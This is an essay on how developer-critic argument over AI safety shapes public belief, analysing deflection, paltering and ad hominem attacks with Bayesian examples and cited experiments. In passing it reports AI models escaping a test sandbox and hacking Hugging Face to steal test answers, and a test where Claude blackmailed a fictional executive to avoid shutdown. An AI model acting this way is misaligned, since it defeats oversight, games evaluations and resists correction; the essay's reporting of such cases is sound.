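# How adversarial communication between developers and critics affects what people come to believe about AI safety

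## Who argues about AI safety, and how an argument can help or harm the search for truth

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. These harms range from damage that existing systems already do to the possibility that future systems will escape human control and kill very many people. Developers and critics now argue in public about how likely the worst outcomes are. Developers are the companies that build advanced AI systems and the people who speak for them. Critics are people who publicly argue that developers are causing or risking serious harm, and they include developers' own current and former employees. The argument is adversarial in that both sides are mostly competing to convince voters, legislators, investors and users, rather than each other. These listeners want to know how dangerous AI is but have few ways to find out for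 themselves. How the argument affects their beliefs is a separate question from which side is right.

### The parties in late 2026

In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) found "a range of competing voices and ideologies", rather than the two sides a newcomer might expect, with companies calling their products safe and campaigners calling them dangerous. Even people who make their living from AI hold a wide range of views.

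The heads of several leading developers now give some of the gravest warnings themselves. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called on the whole industry to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) could take over the internet, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly agreed with him. In late July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked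 the US government to help build the tools that would make slowing down possible, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres once led this campaign, but company co-founders and chief scientists increasingly champion it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Other people with money in AI say the warnings are invented. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and that the people predicting it "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). At an investors' conference, he said that the industry was about to launch security products and asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia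 CEO Jensen Huang*, reported the remark and pointed out that Huang also has a stake, since he sells more chips when AI grows faster and faces fewer restrictions. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a plan to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Proponents of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also much less keen on a slowdown (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*).

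Outside the companies, extinction-risk critics worry mainly that future AI could escape control or kill very many people. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, as Lichtenberg noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought the dispute to a mass audience, is another of these critics. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it was "insane" to let AI systems take over the design of their own successors unless those systems are clearly aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intended.

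Present-harm critics focus on systems already in use, and many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction or worse. Timnit Gebru, a former Google research scientist, said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that such claims are overblown. She said company leaders market faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, and that this leads to regulatory capture, in which an industry takes control of the rules meant to restrain it. Emily Bender of the University of Washington told KIRO 7, in *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), that regulators should attend to "the real harms", including harms to the environment, labour, education and healthcare.

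Huang said something very similar at a G20 event in September, when he urged governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm". Bender was asking regulators to act against the industry, while Huang was defending its speed. A listener who knew only the two sentences could not tell how much the speakers disagreed.

Government officials disagree with one another about AI risk as much as everyone else does, so governments are not a single party to the argument. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", and Chinese authorities have also dismissed the fears. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a senior Pentagon official rejected the warning in the same week that scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI backed it. Yet Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican like Trump, called the risk "scary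 as hell". In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and urged the companies to agree on a common pace, which they said was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Whether someone is a developer or a critic is a poor guide to whether they are worried about AI, or what worries them. Amodei is a developer, but he also criticized the industry when he told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, takes nearly the opposite view of extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that AI is already doing harm and that a constant focus on end-of-the-world scenarios has made matters worse. Musk took both sides within days. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough,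 2026) quoted him calling the alarm over Coxon's warning a "psy op" (a campaign of psychological manipulation), and by that weekend he was writing "Dario is right".

### Why outsiders depend on testimony

Outsiders can settle arguments about the safety of most products by counting crashes, illnesses or recalls. With advanced AI, they mostly have to take somebody's word for it, partly because the companies that build it hold the best evidence.

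An incident from July 2026 shows how outsiders can depend on a developer's account of its own models. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Part of this account has independent support, because Nolan reported that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of what happened on its side. The more capable of the two models was an internal research prototype, which the company has since deactivated, encrypted and restricted from research access. Several outside experts believe the episode may have reached the level that OpenAI's safety policy labels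 "critical", at which the company has pledged to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did, and the experts could not check for themselves.

Amodei and Altman have since promised outside evaluators better access, which at Anthropic means the same access as an employee. That would help a good deal if it happens. But Amodei has also warned, in an essay summarised in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that the large sums of money at stake will tempt leaders of AI companies to play down risks and hide warning signs. Anthropic did publish one such sign, a test in which Claude blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down, but outsiders cannot tell how many others companies keep private.

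The largest harms also lie in the future, so there are no past cases to calculate a rate from. People rely instead on expert opinion, which varies widely. Huang puts the risk at zero, while Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts it at more than 10% within a decade. Fortune (2026) cited a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced systems. The second figure should have been lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. I would conclude only that specialists hold these estimates loosely. Experience with older systems is also a poor guide, because the systems change so fast. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that only four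 years earlier models could hardly write a single coherent line of code, whereas they now do most of the programming at the leading developers.

Even with the data, most listeners could not tell whether a test was well designed, or whether a given insider is the right person to ask. Marcus pointed out that someone who has worked at a developer can testify to what colleagues there believe, but may have no special knowledge of whether those beliefs are correct. Listeners who cannot weigh the content tend to go by the number of people behind a claim instead, which can mislead them. Twelve hundred signatures are much less than twelve hundred separate pieces of evidence if the signatories read the same incident reports and talk to each other. An audience of 100 million for a warning is even weaker evidence because, as Lichtenberg pointed out, a self-reinforcing wave of attention can amplify a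 false warning as readily as a true one.

### How far a belief should move

To say that an argument misled somebody, one needs an idea of where that person's belief ought to have ended up. Probability theory supplies one. A credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is, as a number from 0 to 1. The same information can take the form of odds, which are the credence divided by one minus the credence, so that a credence of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, is then a single multiplication:

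new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a reader gives a credence of 0.2 to the claim that a new AI model, once customers start using it, will take actions its operators have forbidden. Outside evaluators then test the model. They have a 60% chance of seeing such behaviour if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false, because their artificial set-up might provoke it. A bad result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4 and the reader's credence to 3/7, or about 0.43.

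| What the reader learns | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators observe forbidden behaviour | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Evaluators observe none | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| A company spokesman says the model is under control | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.20 |

The spokesman's statement may be true, but it leaves the reader's estimate at 0.20 because he would have made it even if it were false. A critic's claim that the model is dangerous also leaves the estimate unchanged if the critic would have made it whatever the test had found.

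The first two rows depend on each other. A bad result can raise the reader's credence only if finding nothing would have lowered it. With these numbers, the reader should expect a bad result 28% of the time, so their average credence after the test is 0.28 × 0.43 + 0.72 × 0.11, or 0.20, the same as before the test. Nobody can expect an honest test to raise or lower their credence on average. Amodei made the same point in a passage quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, where he wrote that the hunt for evidence of danger must be one that "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

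By this standard, which applies to developers and critics alike, a practice harms the search for truth when it moves beliefs by an amount the evidence does not warrant. The error can go in any direction. A reader who learns of the bad test result and jumps to 0.8 has treated a likelihood ratio of 3 as if it were 16. A reader who ignores the result because he dislikes the evaluators, and stays at 0.2, has also made an error. Sincere people can fail this standard, and so can people whose conclusions are true, because a bad argument for a true conclusion still teaches people to be confident for the wrong reasons.

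Two readers can both meet the standard and still disagree. A reader who starts at 0.01 and learns of the same bad result should end at about 0.03, far from the other reader's 0.43. In real disputes about AI, nobody knows the likelihoods to one decimal place, and people can reasonably argue about them. But a rough answer is often enough, and a listener can get one by asking how surprising it would be to hear this particular thing from this particular person if the claim were false.

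### The case for adversarial argument

Conflict can still help the search for truth. People are bad at finding faults in work they want to be right, while an opponent has every reason to look for them, so a claim that survives hostile review deserves more confidence than one that survives friendly review. Suppose a company publishes a safety study that a reader thinks is as likely to be sound as flawed. A friendly reviewer, who would notice a real flaw one time in five and never raises a false alarm, reports no flaw. The reader's credence that the study is sound should rise only from 0.50 to about 0.56. Suppose instead that the reviewer is hostile, and would notice a real flaw seven times in ten but raise a false alarm over a sound study one time in ten. If this reviewer reports no flaw, the reader's credence should rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

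Rivalry also makes agreement informative. Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the July statement deserved attention because the companies whose staff signed it are usually bitter rivals. Joint alarm has a high likelihood ratio if the signatories would normally contradict each other. But if, as Palihapitiya suspects, slower development and stricter rules would protect all the leading companies from newcomers, their staff might agree whether or not the danger is real, and the ratio falls towards 1. I find Johnston's argument stronger for the junior signatories, who have less to gain from shutting out competitors, than for the executives. How much stronger depends on what the rules would say.

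The benefit of having an opponent depends on conditions that courts deliberately create. Each side can demand the other's documents, a judge can make a witness answer the question, and jurors hear both cases in full. In the dispute over AI safety, the companies hold most of the documents and nobody acts as judge. The hostile reviewer in the example was useful because he objected far more often to flawed studies than to sound ones. If he objects to everything a company publishes, his objections have a likelihood ratio of 1 and give the reader no evidence about whether a study is sound. A company's replies are just as uninformative if it answers every objection in the same way, whether or not the objection is correct.

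## Deflection: replies that leave the question unanswered

A deflection is a reply that leaves a question unanswered and moves attention to something else. Speakers in the public argument over AI safety can deflect awkward questions because no judge makes them answer. Listeners may believe that a deflection answered the question, whereas they know that a plain refusal did not, as when a company says it cannot discuss a pending court case.

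### The main forms

The simplest way to deflect a question is to answer a related one. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how societies assess extreme risks, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are "not constructive". That conclusion may be right, but it addresses what people should discuss. It doesn't answer whether future AI could kill very many people, which could be true even if talking about it does no good.

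A speaker can also say something true that leaves a false impression, which psychologists call paltering. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers let the company cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise it. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. Nobody has shown that it had, but a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never acts on it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon acknowledged that the clause existed and should not have. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements stopped staff from alerting officials to safety risks, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) recount in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

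Another form of deflection is to point to someone else's fault. In January 2026 Musk told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT, after a post on his social network X linked the chatbot to several deaths. Altman defended OpenAI's efforts to protect vulnerable users, then added that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Autopilot, the driver-assistance software of Musk's carmaker Tesla. Those crashes might be a reason to doubt that Musk is even-handed, but they aren't evidence about whether ChatGPT is safe.

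Developers sometimes shift responsibility to the user. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, which followed months of conversations with ChatGPT. In a court filing in November 2025, the company attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. Defendants usually raise every defence they have, and how a person used a product is relevant to who is liable. But this defence doesn't answer whether the product responds safely to teenagers in distress, some of whom will predictably break the terms of use. Critics of extinction talk can also shift responsibility to users. Swoboda and colleagues quote the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who traced AI risks to "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". People do trust AI too much, but a system's danger depends partly on how ordinary people behave around it, so blaming them does not make it safer.

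Calling for more research is harder to judge, because the evidence sometimes is weak. In a March 2026 trial over whether their products were addictive by design, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence could not support the accusation. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) likened this to the tobacco industry's old demand for more research. The demand becomes a deflection if the speaker never says what result would be enough. Critics do the same when they insist that developers prove a system safe but will not say what would count as proof.

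Lastly, a speaker can recast a question about safety as one about innovation or national rivalry. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he said it could burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation in a competitive global market. Those costs are relevant to whether the bill was worth passing, but they aren't evidence about whether the models are dangerous. Newsom also addressed the danger itself, saying that smaller, specialised models might prove just as disruptive.

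Some campaigners also learn to recast questions. Stuckler, Berteletti and McKee (2026), in *Turning the tables on industry narratives*, advise public-health advocates to respond to arguments about innovation by talking about accountability, and to arguments about personal choice by talking about "freedom from manipulation". Anyone who followed this advice in a debate about AI would also be replacing the question with one they preferred. But the paper's idea of accountability includes a demand for independent evidence, which brings the debate back to whether the product is harmful.

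### What listeners notice

Listeners often fail to notice when a speaker dodges a question. Rogers and Norton demonstrated this in *The Artful Dodger*, a set of four experiments published in 2011. In the first, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. The moderator asked one speaker about health care in one version of the clip and about illegal drug use in the other, and the speaker gave the same answer about universal health care both times. Viewers then had to pick the moderator's question from a list of four.

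Among viewers given no special instructions, 88% correctly identified the question if the speaker had answered it, but only 39% did if he had dodged it. Most of those who missed the dodge thought the question had been about health care. Of the viewers told to concentrate on whether they liked the speakers, 25% identified the dodged question, which is no better than guessing. Of those told to check whether the speakers were answering the question, 69% identified it.

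The second experiment, with 243 listeners, included a clumsier dodge, in which the speaker answered a question about the War on Terror with his usual answer about health care. This time 70% remembered the question, and they liked and trusted him less. He scored 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 6, against 3.46 when he answered the question he was asked. The subtler dodge, from drugs to health care, lowered his score only slightly, to 3.28. In the third experiment, listeners gave 2.78 to a speaker who answered the right question with many "um"s and "uh"s, and 3.24 to one who smoothly answered the wrong question. A safety researcher who hesitates because the honest answer is complicated could therefore make a worse impression than a press officer who changes the subject.

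Rogers and Norton also found that a simple remedy, keeping the text of the question on screen during the answer, raised the share of viewers who could identify a dodged question from 39% to 88%.

The exact rates depend on the set-up. After the same dodge, 54% of listeners remembered the question correctly in the second experiment and 67% did in the third. Recall is also an imperfect measure of whether people notice an evasion, since a viewer might notice one and still forget what the moderator had asked. People who follow AI closely may do better than these viewers, who were watching strangers in an invented debate. In the first experiment, though, people who had voted in the previous presidential election missed the dodge as often as non-voters.

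A listener who doesn't notice that a reply dodged the question can change their belief in the wrong direction. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model takes actions its operators have forbidden, and a journalist asks the company about it. If the model behaves well, the company says so plainly 80% of the time and dodges the question 20% of the time. If the model misbehaves, the company dodges 70% of the time, admits the problem 20% of the time and falsely denies it 10% of the time. A dodge is therefore 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely if the model misbehaves, so a listener who notices it should go from 20% to about 47%. A listener who mistakes it for a plain denial will use a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 instead, and end up at about 3%.

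These probabilities are invented, and companies can have innocent reasons to avoid a question, such as a lawsuit or an unfixed security flaw. If they would avoid it just as often whatever the truth, the ratio is 1 and the dodge is no evidence. Even then, the listener should stay at 0.20 rather than fall to 0.03.

True but misleading statements can deceive people almost as well as lies. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who, unknown to them, was working for the researchers. The land was worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development, which every buyer intended. When the sellers asked about the buyers' plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and the rest paltered, giving true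 but misleading replies such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's reply | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Honesty rating after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| True but misleading statement | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

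Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards, their trust in the palterers fell by 1.85 points on a seven-point scale, nearly as much as the 2.24-point fall for the liars. Paltering therefore loses a speaker little trust unless someone later reveals the missing facts, which AI companies often hold internally.

Francesca Gino, a co-author of *Artful Paltering*, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 over accusations, which she denies, that she falsified data in other papers. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four collaborators on the paper say she had no part in collecting data for the land experiment, and the fourth does not know. The same three say she did help collect data for the survey of 184 executives, 52% of whom reported paltering in some or most of their negotiations, so the 52% figure deserves more caution.

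A speaker can also answer a question with another question. Bradford Bitterly and Maurice Schweitzer studied this tactic in eight experiments for *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (2020). Deflecting harmed trust and liking less than openly declining to answer, and harmed the speaker's reputation less than a detected deception. In some cases it worked out better than honesty, for example when the question was about the speaker's past untrustworthy behaviour. In an earlier poster, Bitterly and Schweitzer (2017) proposed that deflection works because people feel obliged to answer a direct question. The deflector leaves the original question unanswered and relies on the other person feeling obliged to answer the new one.

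Their experiments concern people dealing with each other directly, such as negotiators. A public exchange also has an audience, and the counter-question may contain a real argument that listeners can evaluate. In 2016 an interviewer confronted Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, with a scenario in which AI causes human extinction. Schmidt replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and asked whether they wouldn't then turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues object that a superintelligent system, one that far exceeds humans in almost every kind of thinking, could manipulate people and acquire resources before anyone turned it off. By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

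In an article by Knowledge at Wharton, Schweitzer gives an example of successful deflection from the 2016 US election. When reporters kept asking Donald Trump whether he would release his tax returns, he replied by asking about Hillary Clinton's emails. This is whataboutism, or answering an accusation with an accusation about someone else. In *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, Chow and Levin (2024) tested its effect on American survey respondents. When a foreign government met US criticism by pointing to similar American misdeeds, respondents supported the American position less. Altman's remark about Autopilot has the same structure. But Chow and Levin's respondents were judging their own country, and people may react differently when two companies accuse each other.

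### Counting deflections in the news

None of these experiments show how common deflection is in the argument over AI. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to count something like it, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms through which companies can bend regulation towards their own interests, and found 249 instances in 100 news stories. They also found arguments justifying these practices in 49 of the stories. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 stories), followed by complaints about red tape (15) and appeals to the national interest, which include warnings about falling behind in "the AI race".

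Only some of the 249 are deflection. The 27 mechanisms include playing down risks and complaining that rules are unfair, but also bribery, event sponsorship and officials taking jobs in the industry they used to regulate.

The combined total of 249 depends partly on how the researchers mixed two groups of stories. Twenty-five came from a collection they had built up over months of discussion about regulatory capture, choosing stories because they were about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from a systematic search around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected stories but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. In their online summary, Birhane and colleagues describe all 100 stories as coming from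 around the four events, which is true of only 75.

The coding also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each story independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 stories, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to produce a final list, but other readers might well have arrived at a different one.

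The paper openly argues that governments and companies are jointly capturing regulation and that policymakers should treat this as an emergency. That does not make its count wrong. It is a more serious problem that the method is unlikely to produce evidence against this view. Suppose an official sincerely and correctly believes that a rule would do more harm than good, and says so in terms the industry also uses. A coder could easily record that as a government adopting the industry's framing. The total might then be high whether or not companies had captured the regulator, so a high total is only weak evidence of capture, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The coders did label 11 of the Reuters stories as showing no capture, so a story could at least score zero.

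Birhane and colleagues write that they are not trying to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their count shows that reporters describe a wide range of these practices and that a few arguments about innovation and red tape recur. It cannot show that deflection is increasing or that it changes what readers believe. It also cannot show that developers deflect more than critics do, because the researchers did not code critics' tactics.

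### Is talk of extinction itself a deflection?

Many present-harm critics believe the biggest deflection is the warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Kayser-Bril argues that earlier industries asked for more evidence of harm, whereas AI executives draw attention to enormous harms that have not happened. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. At the time, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating it, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril says that some months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

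This sequence fits a deliberate strategy about as well as it fits executives who were worried but unwilling to stop while their rivals carried on. Kayser-Bril does not claim to have evidence of a plan. He thinks it more likely that the executives saw how powerful the story was and pushed ahead with it.

He also overstates how new the worry was. He writes that US government documents from years such as 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. But *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report from October 2016, described a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humans "extinct at worst", though it advised that such concerns should have little influence on current policy.

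The industry has not followed a single strategy either. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was sceptical of futuristic predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention. Huang has said much the same. A developer can avoid a question about extinction by turning to present harms as easily as it can use extinction to avoid a question about those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into steps and found little support for most of them. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but readers can check the reasoning. Critics say extinction talk attracts investment, and funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Critics also say extinction talk makes politicians neglect current problems,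 yet Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. One governor's choices are weak evidence about politicians in general. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real, since a regulator worried about bias might focus on cleaning up training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction.

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would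 matter, depending on the study.

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third studies. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first study, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second study, as critics feared, the existential headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though the result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. The third and largest study, with 4,800 people, tested for this effect again and found a small, non-significant change in the opposite direction (+0.11). In every group in that study, people thought immediate harms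 more likely than existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about present harms in the short term, but they leave open what months of coverage might do. Participants could also raise their ratings of concern for both at once, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends eight of its ten days of hearings on extinction has only two left for discrimination. Hoes was cautious too, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, points out that the experiments do not settle what happens to political agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

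*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children were the strongest. Talking about extinction would therefore be a poor way for the industry to frighten the public into submission. But an industry that wanted a quiet public might still benefit if campaigners and journalists spent their time on the theme that moves people least, and this could happen even if nobody became less worried about jobs or children. To test this, researchers would have to track hearing days, grants and enforcement budgets over several years, and compare places where extinction dominated the debate with places where it did not.

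## Attacks on the speaker: motives, funding and character

An ad hominem attack is a reply that criticizes a speaker's character, motives, funding or competence instead of their claim. It can mislead listeners, since a greedy or dishonest person may still say something true. But it can also help them decide whom to believe, which matters when they cannot check the claim themselves.

### How far an accusation moves people

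*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on scientists with attacks on their studies. Participants read scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The claims were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already have a firm opinion. Some came with a sentence criticising the study, the scientist or both. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". The researchers then measured how far each kind of criticism moved the rating from the average for the same claim without criticism.

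| What participants learned | Shift among 439 students | Shift among 199 US adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
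| Other researchers considered the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The researchers had expected a flaw in the study to do more damage than a conflict of interest, but the difference was not significant in either experiment. The two kinds of fabrication also did not differ significantly from either of these or from each other. The attacks on competence had no significant effect.

A conflict of interest should usually count for less than a missing control group. A study of cancer rates without a control group gives almost no reason to believe its conclusion, whereas a scientist who takes consulting fees may still have collected sound data. Participants therefore gave either too much weight to the fee or too little to the flaw. The experiments can't show which, because their baseline was people's opinion after a scientist had vouched for the claim. Some participants may not have understood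 why the flaws mattered, though Barnes and colleagues think most did, since the questionnaire explicitly said what was wrong.

van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, looked at the person who disagrees. They wrote 16 short news stories in which one scientist announced a finding and another called it debatable. The second scientist worked either in the relevant field or in a different one, and either had a vested interest or did not. In one story, for example, the dissenter worked for a maker of weight-loss pills. The researchers ran the experiment with 105 Australian psychology students, then with 110 people recruited online from 22 countries, and then with 105 Australians recruited online.

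All three groups believed a finding less when the dissenter was an expert in the field. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students' average belief was 5.54 if the dissenter was an expert and 6.19 if not. The gap was 0.30 points in the international group and 0.46 among the other Australians. A vested interest affected only the students' belief, which was slightly higher when the dissenter had one (6.06 against 5.67). Participants in the third experiment also rated the dissenter's trustworthiness. A vested interest lowered that rating from 4.95 to 3.96 but did not significantly change how much they believed the finding he disputed.

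The two papers seem to disagree about whether conflicts of interest matter to readers, but they presented the conflicts differently. Barnes and colleagues described the scientist's consulting work in a separate sentence. van Antwerpen and colleagues put the interest in the dissenter's job description, where readers had to notice it themselves, and the third group spotted vested interests less reliably than expertise. I think people react much more strongly to an accusation of bias than to a bias that nobody points out. If so, they will most doubt whoever is accused most often, who may not be the person with the most at stake. Nobody has tested this directly, and neither experiment was about AI.

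### When a speaker's motives are relevant

A speaker's motives matter to the extent that listeners rely on the speaker's word. Suppose a company sells software that it says will catch AI agents when they disobey instructions, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that it works. A tester then reports that it does. An unbiased tester would have an 80% chance of reporting this if the software works and a 16% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 80/16 = 5, which raises the reader's estimate to 56%.

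The reader then learns that the company paid the tester, and decides that there is a 50% chance the tester would have reported success whatever happened. The probability of a positive report is now:

- if the claim is true, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90
- if the claim is false, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58

The ratio falls to 0.90/0.58, or about 1.55, and the reader's credence should be 0.28 instead of 0.56. Different degrees of bias give these results:

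| Chance that the tester reports success regardless | Likelihood ratio | Reader's credence after a positive report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 3.36 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 1.55 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 1.07 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Even a modest suspicion of bias makes the report much weaker evidence. But bias of this kind can never push the ratio below 1, so it cannot turn a positive report into evidence that the software fails. A reader who drops from 0.56 to 0.28 after learning of the payment is reasoning well, but one who drops to 0.05 has treated "he was paid to say it" as though it meant "it is false". To go below 0.20, the reader would need some other reason, such as evidence that the company only hires testers for products that have already failed.

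A report that goes against the tester's interest is as strong evidence as the same report from an unbiased tester. The paid tester would report failure with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 if the software works and 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42 if it does not. The ratio, about 0.24, is the same for an unbiased tester. A listener therefore needs to know which conclusion a speaker's interest favors before discounting what they say, and people in the dispute over AI often disagree about that.

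Payment to a tester is a reason to discount only the claims that readers must take on trust. If the tester publishes the software, the test and the results, a rival can repeat the work, and the payment matters much less.

### Who funds the critics?

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees. Encode had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company, and had worked on SB 53, a California bill requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Calvin made the subpoena public that October, after the bill had become law (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to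 NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

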